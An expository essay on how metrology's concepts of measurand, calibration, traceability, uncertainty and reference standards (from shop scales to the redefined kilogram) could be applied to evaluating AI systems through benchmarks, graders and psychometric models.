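# Metrology, calibration and traceability as models for AI evaluation

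## How metrology makes measurements comparable, and what AI evaluation lacks

Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists define units, build the standards that put those units into practice, and maintain the chains of comparison that connect ordinary instruments, such as petrol pumps and bathroom scales, to those standards. Because of their work, a kilogram of rice is the same amount in Lagos as in Lima.

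AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to find out what they can do and how they tend to behave. Its result, too, is usually a number, such as the percentage of exam questions a model gets right or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Buyers use these numbers to choose between products, and developers use some of them to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. But when one laboratory reports 81% for a model and another reports 87%, there is often no agreed way to tell whether they ran different tests, one of them made a mistake, or the difference is due to chance. Metrologists have worked on the same problem for physical quantities since the nineteenth century, and some AI researchers now want to use their methods.

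### From the shop scale to the kilogram

Suppose a customer puts a piece of cheese on a shop scale and the display shows 1,001 g. Metrologists have a separate word for almost every part of this event. The usual source is the *International vocabulary of metrology* (VIM) (JCGM, 2012), written by a joint committee of international scientific and standards organisations.

The *measurand* is the quantity someone intends to measure, in this case the mass of the cheese. Defining it includes deciding whether to count the wrapper. In the United States, shops must deduct the wrapper's weight, and inspectors even thaw packages of frozen shrimp to check that customers are not paying for ice, according to *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?*, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Other quantities need a more careful definition. JCGM gives the example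 of a steel rod whose length someone wants to know at 20 °C. In a room at 23 °C the rod has a different length, so even a perfect reading needs a correction.

The *indication* is the number that the instrument provides: 1,001 g. The *measurement result* is what a careful person would conclude from it, namely a value for the measurand along with a statement of how far off that value might be. To get from one to the other, someone has to know how this particular scale behaves, and that takes a *measurement standard*: an object, substance or system with a stated value and a stated uncertainty that serves as a reference. A 1 kg steel weight with a certificate is one. (English also uses "standard" for a written specification, which is what people in AI policy usually mean by it. French keeps the two apart, as *étalon* and *norme*.)

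*Calibration* has two steps. First, someone places standards on the scale and records how its indications relate to their known values. Second, they turn that relation into a rule for converting later indications into results. If the 1,000 g weight gives 1,001 g, the rule is to subtract 1 g near this load. The cheese therefore weighs 1,000 g, with some uncertainty. *Metrological Traceability*, a NIST policy document by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, defines *measurement uncertainty* as the doubt about the measurand's true value that remains after measurement. The display here rounds to the nearest gram, so the readings for the weight and the cheese can each be off by up to half a gram. If other sources of uncertainty are negligible, the result is 1,000 g ± 0.8 g at about 95% confidence.

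Calibrating a scale leaves it unchanged. A technician who alters a setting until the display shows 1,000 g for the 1,000 g weight is making an *adjustment*, and JCGM warns against confusing the two. A scale must be calibrated before it is adjusted, and it usually needs calibrating again afterwards. The inspector who visits the shop may do neither, and instead check that the scale's errors stay within a legal limit. This is *verification*, and it ends in a pass or a fail.

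All of this depends on the inspector's weights, which also need checking because moisture and wear change them. In the American system, as NIST describes it, inspectors carry field weights, usually in steps of 1, 2 and 5 pounds for a grocery scale. State or local laboratories periodically compare these with working standards that stay in the laboratory. They calibrate the working standards against reference weights from NIST, which go back to NIST at intervals for comparison with the official kilogram. The kilogram was a metal cylinder until 2019 and has since been defined using a constant of nature.

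The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) drafts model rules for measuring instruments, and its limits give a sense of the sizes involved. One of its example scales weighs up to 15 kg and has 1 g divisions for loads up to 2 kg. The table shows three of the accuracy classes that OIML (2004) sets out for the weights.

| Link in the chain | Largest permitted error at 1 kg |
|---|---|
| Shop scale in use | ±2 g |
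| Shop scale at its first verification | ±1 g |
| Class M1 weight | ±0.05 g |
| Class F1 weight | ±0.005 g |
| Class E1 weight | ±0.0005 g |

A test weight's error may be at most a third of the scale's own limit. For the stricter limit of 1 g, the maximum is 0.33 g, which allows a class M1 weight but rules out class M3, whose permitted error is 0.5 g. This margin keeps the reference's contribution to the total uncertainty small, because independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A reference that is a third as uncertain as the step below it raises the total by only about 5% (√(1² + (1/3)²) ≈ 1.05).

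Under the VIM's definition, a measurement result has *metrological traceability* when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. Possolo and colleagues insist that only results can be traceable, not scales, laboratories or companies. Owning an instrument that NIST has calibrated is not enough to make a result traceable. Whoever supplies the result must document how they measured, describe the chain, and show that the instrument and the reference were in good order at the relevant times. The user of the result must then judge whether the claim of traceability is valid.

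Traceability also doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is small. A traceable weighing might have an uncertainty of 5 g, which is fine for potatoes. But NIST points out that for truffles at $1,000 a pound, an error of a hundredth of a pound (about 4.5 g) costs the buyer or the seller $10.

### Who maintains the chain

The International System of Units (SI) is at the top. It is the agreed set of units, with seven base units including the kilogram, the metre and the second. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), set up under an 1875 treaty, coordinates the system between countries and keeps a database of what each country's national metrology institute can measure and how well. These institutes, such as NIST in the United States and NPL in the United Kingdom, turn the SI definitions into working standards and calibrate other laboratories' best standards.

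Most everyday calibration and testing happens further down the chain, in laboratories that may be accredited. Accreditation means that an authoritative body has examined the laboratory and formally recognised its competence for specific tasks, but it does not entitle the laboratory to approve products. NIST vouches only for results that it provides itself or through its official programmes, and everyone else must support their own claims. The system works without a single guarantor because each party is responsible for one link and must document it well enough for the next party to check.

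### How an AI evaluation produces a number

Machine-learning researchers already use the word "calibration" for a property of the model under test. They call a model calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model that is wrong half the time can still be calibrated in this sense, as long as it states 50% confidence. Researchers often achieve this by tuning the model's confidence levels, which a metrologist would call adjustment. Calibration in the metrological sense would apply to the test instead, and would establish how the test's scores relate to values from some reference.

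A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, for example 500 of them. To test a model, a program inserts each item into a prompt, which is the text that the model receives. The model may answer immediately, or it may first search the web or run code if the software around it allows that. A grader, which may be a program that looks for an exact match, a second AI model, or a person, then decides whether each answer is correct. Finally, the tester combines the 500 verdicts into one score, such as 87% for 435 correct answers.

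Press releases and leaderboards tend to report this as "Model X scores 87% on benchmark Y". The table shows that sentence alongside the choices behind the score.

| Part of the evaluation | What the tester had to settle | What the sentence reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Which release of the benchmark, and all of it or a sample | The benchmark's name |
| Prompt | Instructions, worked examples, required answer format | Nothing |
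| Model version | The exact version behind a product name that may cover several | The product name |
| Tools and surrounding software | Web search, code execution, how many steps the model may take | Nothing |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness enters the model's choice of words, how long it may reason | Nothing |
| Grader | Program, AI model or person, and the rule for borderline answers | Nothing |
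| Summary score | One attempt or several, and how to combine them | A percentage |

Technical reports often include some of these missing details, though they may be in the appendices, and two reports on the same benchmark may include different ones.

The omissions matter because the unreported choices can change a score substantially, as simple arithmetic shows. A model with a 60% chance of solving each item on any one attempt scores about 60% when it gets one attempt per item. If the tester allows three independent attempts and counts an item as solved when any of them succeeds, the same model's expected score is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A grader that wrongly rejects one correct answer in twenty (because the model wrote "1/2" and the answer key has "0.5") lowers a true score of 90% to 85.5%, and it may also change the ranking if rival models format their answers differently.

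Like the reading on the shop scale, the 87% is an indication. Nobody has related it to a reference or attached an uncertainty to it, and it is not always clear what the measurand was supposed to be. The score is a count of correct answers, and Possolo and colleagues argue that a count depends on a definition of what to count, which needs its own standard. In their example, a technician examines 100 white blood cells and finds that 63 are neutrophils, a particular type. They argue that calling the 63 traceable to the number 1 is true but useless, because the technician also needs a standard for identifying neutrophils, such as a varied set of reference images. Even then, the technician should report something like 63 give or take 8, since another smear of the same person's blood would give a different count. The definition of a "correct answer" in AI evaluation needs a standard in the same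 way. The grader determines what counts as correct, but most scores are published without a description of the grader.

In an AI test, the prompt and the surrounding software could belong either to the instrument or to the thing being measured, whereas a shop scale is clearly separate from the cheese it weighs. Someone who wants to know about the bare model will treat them as part of the instrument and want them to affect the score as little as possible, but for someone about to buy a finished product, they are part of what is being tested. Both people could use the same 87% score, though it may be a good measure for only one of them.

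### Calls for a metrology of AI

The most prominent call so far came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries met to agree on research priorities in AI safety. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several government AI safety institutes, and LNE, France's national metrology laboratory, all in a personal capacity. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) has a short section on metrology. It says that researchers have only recently begun to study metrology in the context of AI risk, and that current approaches "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision". It cites as forerunners the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by 33 governments, and work by Hobbhahn. Elsewhere, it notes that tests of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on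 simple features of the experimental design.

Some developers and regulators tie decisions to thresholds, requiring extra safeguards once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Song and colleagues care about metrology because they expect better metrology to reduce uncertainty, and with it the need for large safety margins. Suppose a developer has promised new safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If the score is uncertain by ten percentage points either way, a cautious developer has to act at 40%. If it is uncertain by three points, the developer can wait until 47%. A model that scores 44% would need the new safeguards only under the less precise measurement.

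The complaint is a judgement by experts, and the passage gives no figures for how poor repeatability is. It also mixes two kinds of problem. Most of its examples concern validity: whether a test measures real ability or only skill at taking tests, whether its results carry over to real use, and whether it captures an abstract notion such as deception at all. Calibration and traceability apply most directly to the other kind, the lack of standardisation, repeatability and precision. A shop scale traceable to the kilogram still cannot show whether a cheese is ripe. Metrologists can help with validity, since they begin by specifying the measurand, but that step requires someone to know what they want to measure, and for "deception" or "general reasoning" working that out is much of the problem.

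For the shop scale, each step from the cheese to the kilogram has a settled answer. For an AI test, someone would have to work out the following:

- What property is the score supposed to measure, of which system, and under what conditions?
- What could serve as the reference? Candidates include an AI model that nobody changes, a guarded set of items, and an agreed procedure. If no SI unit fits, would a unit by convention do?
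- How can a laboratory link its own test to that reference, and what does each link add to the uncertainty?
- How large is the total uncertainty once it includes the prompt, the grader and the choice of items as well as chance?
- How would anyone notice that a test has stopped working, for instance because its questions have leaked into a model's training data?
- If a second laboratory tests the same system, do the two results agree within their stated uncertainties?

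## Saying what is measured: the model behind a score

Suppose a technician in Lagos adjusts an electronic shop scale until it reads correctly, and someone then ships it to Helsinki. The scale now shows about 1,004 g for a kilogram of cheese, an error of about 4 g, twice what OIML's rules allow for a scale in use. The scale is working properly, but it responds to the force on its pan, and gravity is about 0.4% stronger in Helsinki than in Lagos. The cheese still has a mass of 1,000 g, but nobody can work that out from the reading without knowing how the scale works and where it is.

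Philosophers of measurement call this kind of knowledge a model, a word AI researchers use for the system under test. A *measurement model* is a simplified description of how an instrument, an object and their surroundings together produce a reading. Since the early 2000s, several scholars have argued, mostly from studying what metrologists do, that every measurement result depends on such a model. They include Eran Tal, a philosopher at McGill University, the measurement scientist Luca Mari, and Marcel Boumans, who works on the history and philosophy of economics. If they are right, drawing a conclusion about an AI system from a benchmark score also requires a measurement model.

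### From an indication to a result

Tal's *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes measurement on two levels. On the concrete level, an object interacts with an instrument in some environment and leaves the instrument in a final state, called the indication, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a questionnaire. On the abstract level, people represent the interaction by a set of parameters, one of which is the measurand, and infer from the indication which values of the measurand are reasonable. The measurement result is this inferred claim about the object.

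For the scale in Helsinki, the inference starts from a display of 1,004 g. It assumes that the display is proportional to the force on the pan (the instrument), that local gravity is 0.4% stronger than where the technician adjusted the scale (the environment), and that the cheese isn't drying out during the weighing (the object). Together, the reading and these assumptions give a mass of 1,000 g. Each correction also adds some uncertainty, because the values it relies on, such as local gravity, have to be measured too.

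In the doctoral dissertation *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), Tal writes that to measure a physical quantity is to estimate the value of a parameter in an idealised model of a physical process. Mari even writes, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that a result is "meaningful only in the context of a metrological model".

The same indication can therefore support different results. Suppose a grader accepts 435 of an AI system's 500 benchmark answers, or 87%. If the measurand is the share of these 500 answers that this particular grader accepts, the result is 87% and hardly any modelling is necessary, but few people care about that quantity. Suppose instead that the questions have four options each, and the measurand is the share of questions to which the system knows the answer. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it gets a quarter of those questions right by luck,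 and the result is about 83% ((0.87 − 0.25)/0.75). If the answers are free text, the measurand is the share that are correct, and the grader rejects one correct answer in twenty but never accepts a wrong one, the result is about 92% (0.87/0.95).

Checking the assumptions would help an evaluator choose the right correction, but running the same test again would not. The evaluator could look at whether the system's wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, as they should be if it guesses at random, or ask an expert to mark a sample of the answers that the grader rejected.

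### Calibration as a test of the measurement model

The rule that takes someone from indications to results is a *calibration function*. As Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, explains with reference to Boumans and Mari, it relates the possible values of the measurand, the possible indications and the possible values of outside influences. For the scale, a simple version is:

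indication = mass × (local gravity ÷ gravity where the technician adjusted the scale)

One way to find such a function is *black-box* calibration, which ignores what is inside the instrument. People put weights of 200 g, 500 g, 1 kg and 2 kg on the scale, write down the readings and draw a line through them. This takes little effort and is often good enough. But the line holds only under conditions like those of the calibration, and the method doesn't show which conditions matter. A table of readings from Lagos is wrong in Helsinki, and nothing in the table would make its owner suspect that. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept*, a NIST paper by Phillips, Estler and colleagues, therefore emphasizes both the definition of the measurand and the conditions under which calibration results are valid.

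In *white-box* calibration, people describe the scale's working parts, such as the force sensor and its response to temperature, and derive what the display should show. They can predict the 1,004 g reading before the scale ships. *Modeling Strategies for Measuring Phenomena In- and Outside the Laboratory* (Boumans, 2012) describes a compromise, the *grey-box* model, which consists of modules. Each module is a black box but connects to the others through a standard interface, which keeps a complicated system manageable.

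Tal's *Calibration* (2017) concludes that calibrating an instrument means building models of the measurement process, deriving predictions from them and testing those predictions. If a certified 1 kg weight reads 1,004 g in Helsinki, as the model predicts, the model has passed a test. If it reads 1,009 g, some assumption is wrong. The sensor may be worn, or the counter may slope. Subtracting 9 g from every reading would give the right result for that weight on that day, but without knowing the cause, the shopkeeper has little reason to expect the same correction to work for a heavier load or in a colder month.

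AI evaluators could try either kind of calibration. For the black-box kind, they might take ten AI systems whose ability to fix software bugs experts have assessed slowly and expensively, run a cheap benchmark on all ten, and fit a curve from benchmark score to expert assessment. (How to get trustworthy assessments of the ten is a separate problem.) They could then use the curve to estimate an eleventh system's ability from its score, as long as that system resembles the other ten. If its developer trained it on the benchmark's questions, the curve will overestimate its ability, and the evaluators couldn't tell from the score alone.

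A full white-box calibration would need a far more detailed theory of how the AI system arrives at its answers than researchers have. The grey-box approach seems more practical, because an AI test already comes in parts: the items, the prompt, the surrounding software and the grader. An evaluator can test the grader separately by giving it 1,000 answers that experts have marked. If the grader rejects 5% of the correct answers and accepts none of the wrong ones, the measurement model predicts that replacing it with the experts would raise a score of 87% to about 92%. Experts can then grade a sample of the system's benchmark answers to test that prediction.

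### Accuracy without access to the true value

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists generally cannot know the exact true value of a continuous quantity, so they cannot check whether a measurement is accurate in the intuitive sense of being close to that value. They can only compare imperfect measurements with each other, and if those measurements share a bias, they will agree and still be wrong.

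Timekeeping shows how metrologists deal with this. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) uses it as the main example from metrology. The SI second is the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a certain transition in a caesium-133 atom. The definition assumes a completely undisturbed atom, with no magnetic or gravitational field, thermal radiation or other atoms nearby. No laboratory has such an atom. Instead, more than a dozen very good atomic clocks around the world come close to the ideal conditions in different ways, and therefore tick at slightly different rates.

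Metrologists model each of these clocks and estimate how far its conditions push its frequency away from the ideal, rather than declaring any one of them correct. To correct for the effect of neighbouring atoms, for instance, they measure the frequency at several densities of atoms and extrapolate to zero density. With made-up numbers, if the frequency is 16, 14 and 12 units above some fixed mark at densities of 3, 2 and 1, a straight line gives 10 at density zero. The uncertainty of that extrapolation becomes part of the clock's uncertainty. When a laboratory later calibrates a lesser clock against this one, it accounts for the estimated bias and uncertainty, so that it doesn't pass the reference's biases on to the lesser clock. After these corrections, clocks whose raw rates disagree give consistent estimates of time.

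Accuracy in this sense concerns the quality of an inference, which depends on how narrow a range of values people can reasonably attribute to the measurand, given their data and everything else they know. The encyclopedia names two requirements for such an inference. Its assumptions have to fit background theory about the quantity, which gives some reason to believe that people are measuring what they intend to. Results from different instruments, environments and measurement models also have to agree, because otherwise the number might be a product of one set-up.

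This can look circular, because scientists need theory to judge an instrument and instruments to test the theory. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang has shown how the science of temperature dealt with the problem. People started with a rough sense of hot and cold, built crude devices to rank things by how hot they were, used those devices to correct their original sense, and then built better ones. By the mid-nineteenth century, they had settled on the expansion of air as their standard, after detailed experiments on how well thermometers with different fluids reproduced their results.

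This means that AI evaluators don't need a finished definition of "reasoning" before they write a test for it. But the thermometer took generations to develop, and the things it measured, such as boiling water, behaved the same way throughout, whereas AI developers replace their systems every few months.

### What no better instrument removes

Suppose an engineering drawing specifies "the length of the rod" for a one-metre steel rod. The rod grows by about 12 micrometres per degree, so in a workshop where the temperature varies between 18 and 25 °C, its length varies by about 84 micrometres. Every length in that range fits the description "the length of the rod". Adding "at 20 °C" to the drawing narrows the range, but using a laser that measures to a tenth of a micrometre doesn't.

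JCGM's vocabulary defines *definitional uncertainty* as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand. It sets a practical minimum on the uncertainty of any measurement of that measurand, and it never disappears entirely. The philosopher Paul Teller's example is the phrase "the velocity of sound in air", which assumes uniform temperature, pressure and chemical composition, and removing every such idealisation would take an infinite amount of detail. In practice, people add detail until the remaining vagueness is too small to matter for their purpose.

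"The ability to fix software bugs" defines what is being measured much less fully than "the length of a rod" does. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) lists what an evaluation has to specify, including the system's exact version, its settings, its tools and the limits on how much text it may process.

Now imagine that evaluators test a single AI model, whose weights nobody changes, under three different specifications. The scores in the table are invented.

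| Specification | Conditions | Bugs fixed | Who would want this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Developer's standard interface, clear bug report, one attempt | 50% | A buyer comparing products |
| Best effort | Specialists tune prompts and tools for weeks on other bugs, then allow several attempts and long running times | 78% | A developer who must add safeguards above some level of ability |
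| Typical user | Bug reports as ordinary programmers write them | 41% | An employer estimating how much time staff will save |

The 41% could come about as follows. In 70% of cases the programmer describes the bug properly, and the system fixes half of those bugs. In the other 30% the programmer leaves out something essential, and the system fixes only a fifth of those bugs (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%).

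These numbers don't contradict each other because each is a result for a different measurand. But if a report gives only a score for "bug-fixing ability", that score could be anything between 41% and 78%, depending on the specification. Testing 10,000 bugs can reduce the error due to chance to about one percentage point, but it doesn't reduce the 37-point gap between the specifications.

AI researchers call the work of drawing out a system's performance *elicitation*. Whether the prompt is a source of error or part of the measurand's definition depends on the specification. Under the best-effort specification, elicitation is roughly part of the instrument, because the model has a certain ability and a skilled tester brings it out. If another laboratory finds a better prompt and gets 83%, then 78% was too low because the elicitation was not good enough. Under default settings, the result stays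 at 50%, because the better prompt is not part of the default. Evaluators therefore have to decide which measurand they mean before they can judge whether a prompt was good or bad.

Like the undisturbed caesium atom, the best-effort measurand refers to conditions nobody can produce. No laboratory can show that a better prompt doesn't exist. Evaluators could copy the clockmakers and record how the score changes with effort, say 71% after one week, 76% after two and 78% after four, and conclude that it will level off near 80%. This argument is weaker than the one about the clock, because physicists have a theory of how the frequency depends on the density of atoms, but no comparable theory rules out that somebody will find a trick in the fifth week that adds ten points. Limiting the definition is probably wiser, for example to what four specialists can achieve in four weeks at a cost of $50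 per bug. A second laboratory could then measure the same thing, although it would no longer be quite what the developer wanted to know.

### Correct records of the wrong quantity

An evaluator can define a measurand carefully and still collect data about a different one. Tal's 2023 paper is about this problem in medicine. The AI system is the instrument there because doctors use it to estimate something about a patient. Developers test it by comparing its predictions with hospital records (the "labels").

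In 1995, Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team that built programs to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Caruana trained a neural network to predict which patients would die. In 86% of pairs made up of one patient who died and one who survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died. But another program, which produced readable rules from the same data, concluded that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The computer scientists talked to physicians and arrived at a likely explanation. Doctors gave more resources to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma and often admitted them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate.

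The records correctly showed who died under the care each patient received, but the doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care. Suppose that 15% of asthmatics would die with ordinary care but only 5% do in intensive care, and that 10% of other patients die. A program that predicts 5% for asthmatics matches the records exactly, but it also puts them behind everyone else in the queue for a bed.

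Tal calls this *target specification bias*, a mismatch between the target decision-makers define and the one the labels represent. Correcting faulty records (a clerk enters a death as a survival) and labels that misdescribe the world (a test misses a tumour) would not remove it. More data from the same hospital wouldn't expose it, because the hospital goes on treating asthmatics the same way.

Defenders of the usual practice could reply that machine learning is only supposed to reproduce the patterns in the data, and that a program that does so is accurate. Tal answers that this confuses the labels with the thing they stand in for. His answer is convincing for a hospital, since a doctor has no interest in predicting the hospital's own records. Tal allows that matching the labels may be enough for low-stakes uses such as shopping recommendations.

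As a remedy, Tal wants developers to report accuracy relative to the target that decision-makers have in mind, with a margin of uncertainty, but admits that methods for doing so are in their infancy in machine learning. A clock laboratory can vary the density of its atoms, but a hospital cannot withhold intensive care from asthmatics to see how many die, so it has to rely on causal analysis of existing data and on clinical judgement about which comparisons make sense. Patients, doctors and insurers may also want different targets, a complication that does not arise for the second as a unit of time.

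The same bias can affect a test of an AI system. Someone who builds a bug-fixing benchmark from public software projects will usually choose bugs that a programmer has already fixed, because the fix supplies the answer key. Bugs that nobody managed to reproduce are left out. Even if the answer key is flawless and the sample is large, the score won't measure the share of a buyer's own bugs that the system would fix, which is the quantity the buyer cares about.

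Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that benchmarks capture a system's immediate output but not what happens when people use it. They call for field tests, which should start with a description of the setting, written with help from the people affected. Field tests would be the obvious way to measure the typical-user quantity in the table above, but they would be less useful for measuring the best-effort quantity, since ordinary users seldom push a system to its limits.

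### Benchmarks as instruments

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) proposes that researchers treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument. It observes that in other sciences, people who report a mass or a speed also report the characteristics of the instrument they used, such as its precision (how much its readings vary on repetition) and its resolution (the smallest change it can detect). AI researchers often compare two systems on a human-labelled dataset without saying whether the dataset can detect a difference as small as the one they found. The paper works through the idea with a benchmark of word pairs that people had rated for similarity.

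In practice, the people who wrote the labels become part of the instrument. If a second group relabels the same items and a system's score moves by two points even though its answers are the same, a one-point lead over a rival means very little. Measuring this variation is a modest and useful step that evaluators can take without settling any philosophical question. They still need to specify the measurand, because a benchmark could have excellent precision and resolution even if nobody knows what it measures.

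Later authors have mostly developed these ideas conceptually. Carro and colleagues built a framework for what to specify and tried it on three published papers. Schwartz and colleagues, five of whom work at NPL, mention work on definitions, calibration and uncertainty for AI, and say that much remains to be done, including on how to interpret the values. A proposal by Perrier, discussed below, brings Tal's distinction between indications and results to AI evaluation.

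### Is a coherent story enough?

A sceptic may worry that this makes measurement too easy. A developer could write an internally consistent measurement model in which its own benchmark measures "general reasoning", and the score might then count as a measurement of general reasoning.

Internal consistency is only part of what the account requires. The result also has to agree with results from other instruments and under other conditions, and the measurement model has to make predictions that could fail. In *Measurement Outside the Laboratory*, Boumans (2005) asks for an invariant relationship between the property and what the instrument shows. Boumans argues that economists can rarely eliminate outside influences but can still measure accurately where those influences are negligible. If the benchmark measures general reasoning, rewording the questions without changing their meaning should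 hardly change the score. If rewording lowers the score from 87% to 74%, the developer's measurement model has failed, even if it is internally consistent.

Still, agreement between tests is weak evidence when they can all go wrong in the same way. The encyclopedia gives the example of using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when they get hotter. The thermometer itself relies on expansion, but scientists can avoid this circularity by calibrating it against a gas thermometer, which works on another principle. Ten benchmarks that all take their questions from public exams can't check one another in this way, because all ten may have ended up in the training data. The requirement to fit background theory is also weaker for AI than for clocks. Physicists know a good deal about what disturbs a caesium atom, but there is no established theory of general reasoning that could contradict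 a developer's assumptions.

A developer whose benchmark disagrees with everyone else's can also claim that it measures something different, and sometimes this will be true. Tal's dissertation treats a similar question about physical measurement as open: when disagreement between instruments is a sign of error, and when it means that they measure different quantities. The best protection against using this claim as an excuse is probably to write down the measurand, and which other tests should agree, before running the comparison.

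### Psychometrics and the traits of AI systems

Most of the examples so far are physical quantities, and it's reasonable to doubt that deceptiveness or reasoning ability are anything like mass. Perrier partly shares this doubt in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Perrier assigns hardware to metrology, since power consumption and running time have SI units. But behaviour such as scheming or collusion may have more in common with the mental traits that psychometrics measures through tests.

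One of the simplest tools in psychometrics is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960. It assigns each person an ability and each question a difficulty on a common scale. The difference between the two is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

If a person's ability equals the difficulty of the question, the chance of success is 50%. If the ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the odds of success are about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. When the model fits, two laboratories can use different questions and still place their subjects on the same scale, because the questions' difficulties account for the difference between the tests.

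This is a measurement model in the sense described above, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as an example, with the raw questionnaire score as the indication and the ability as the result. The psychometrician Mark Wilson argues that such models can be used to construct measurement standards in the metrologist's sense. Perrier also wants to combine psychometrics and metrology, and treats a benchmark score as an indication from which a capability can be inferred with a statistical model. Evaluators can therefore draw on both fields. For behavioural traits, psychometrics can supply a measurement model where no physical theory is available, and the metrologist's questions about references, uncertainty and agreement between laboratories still apply.

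But the statistics can fail. Perrier points out that one AI system may be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. If system A fixes more bugs in Python and system B fixes more in C, a single number for "bug-fixing ability" will predict both systems' results badly. Evaluators would notice the poor fit and could report two numbers. Some concepts may need many more than two. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that notions like poverty are too many-sided for any single scale, and that people should use a set of measures or choose different measures for different purposes. The "trustworthiness" of an AI system seems to be such a notion.

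The psychologist Joel Michell makes a more basic criticism, that psychometricians assume mental traits are quantities and have never seriously tested this assumption. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that fitting models like Rasch's tests it indirectly, since the fit would be poor if the assumption were wrong. Even if they are right, a good fit doesn't establish which trait the test measures. Psychologists check that separately, for instance by seeing whether different tests of the same trait agree. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova accepts this procedure in principle but complains that happiness researchers often skip the theoretical work of saying what happiness is and rely on what their respondents think. Evaluators of deception in AI systems could make the same mistake if they don't decide, for example, whether a false statement counts as deception when the system had no information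 to the contrary. Two laboratories could then each build a test with excellent statistics but measure different things.

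## Choosing a reference: from the prototype kilogram to fixed AI models

Evaluators who have decided what to measure still need something to measure it against. For the kilogram, metrologists first used an *artefact*, a particular object whose value everyone agreed to accept, and later a constant of nature. Nobody knows of such a constant for reasoning or bug-fixing, so the shared scales that AI researchers have built so far rest on particular AI models and benchmarks. These are artefacts too, and they have some of the same problems as the prototype kilogram.

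### A cylinder in a vault

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one small cylinder of platinum and iridium. According to NIST's *Kilogram*, it sat in a triple-locked vault outside Paris. Six official copies shared the vault, and BIPM has made more than 110 such cylinders for itself and 45 member states. As NIST describes the old system, the prototype had an uncertainty of exactly zero. Comparing a sister copy with a national prototype had an uncertainty of about 3.5 micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram), and by the time a laboratory calibrated a customer's 1 kg weight, the uncertainty was around 20 µg.

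Dust, moisture or the oil from a fingerprint could change the prototype's mass, so its keepers rarely took it out. The first copies matched it in 1889. Scientific American's *The Race to Replace the Kilogram* reports that the copies were slightly heavier when BIPM repeated the comparison after the Second World War and again around 1990. The gap grew to about 50 µg, which National Geographic compares to a grain of salt. OIML allows a shop scale an error 40,000 times as large at one kilogram, but the gap was a problem for the most precise laboratories.

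Nobody could say which object had changed, because a balance only shows the difference between two masses. If a copy is 50 µg heavier than the prototype, the copy may have picked up 50 µg of dirt, or the prototype may have lost 50 µg. Or both may have gained mass, the copy 80 µg and the prototype 30 µg. Michael Stock of BIPM told Scientific American that the prototype had probably lost mass, since it seemed unlikely that all the copies had gained some while the prototype stayed the same. This is a sensible guess, but the copies were made of the same metal and kept in the same vault, so something could have changed them all in the same way. Officially, the prototype's mass was always one kilogram by definition, so if it lost material, the mass of everything else in kilograms increased.

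BIPM had a second problem with the cylinders it used for everyday calibrations. For about two decades after the comparison of the early 1990s, it checked these working standards only against each other. When it took out the prototype again in 2014, it found that the mass unit it had been passing on to other countries was 35 µg off. Stock (2021), in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*, attributes the change to wear. Comparing the working standards with each other had not revealed the full loss because they had worn down together. Most users didn't need to worry, since national institutes' stated uncertainties for 1 kg calibrations ranged from 28 to 1,850 µg, according to CIPM (2015), the committee that supervises BIPM.

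In 2015 BIPM sorted its working standards into three groups by how often it uses them, so that it can check the frequently used ones against others whose mass has hardly changed. At the next recalibration, in 2024, BIPM found an error of 3 µg, well within the stated uncertainty of 5 µg.

This history suggests that an artefact should be stable, and that its keepers need evidence of this from something that wouldn't change in the same way. They also need to let people use it often enough to catch errors, even if each use wears it down a little. Copies help with both needs. The keepers should also plan to replace the artefact while they still have the old one to compare with the new.

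### What a constant of nature adds

In 2019 the kilogram got a new definition, which fixes the Planck constant, a quantity from quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One way to get from this number to a mass is the Kibble balance. An operator first sends a current *I* through a coil in a magnetic field and adjusts it until the magnetic force on the coil balances the weight of the mass *m*. The operator then moves the coil through the same field at speed *v* and measures the voltage *U* that this produces. The strength of the field and the length of the wire affect both steps equally, so they cancel out:

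m × g × v = U × I

Here *g* is the local strength of gravity. Physicists can measure voltage and current through quantum effects that depend on the Planck constant, so the balance relates the mass to that constant without a reference weight.

Ten institutes took part in the latest comparison of such experiments, organised by BIPM. Six used Kibble balances, one used a related device, and three used spheres of very pure silicon, whose mass they can calculate from the number of atoms in each. If the prototype lost mass now, all ten could notice. They could also notice a fault in one experiment that the others didn't share.

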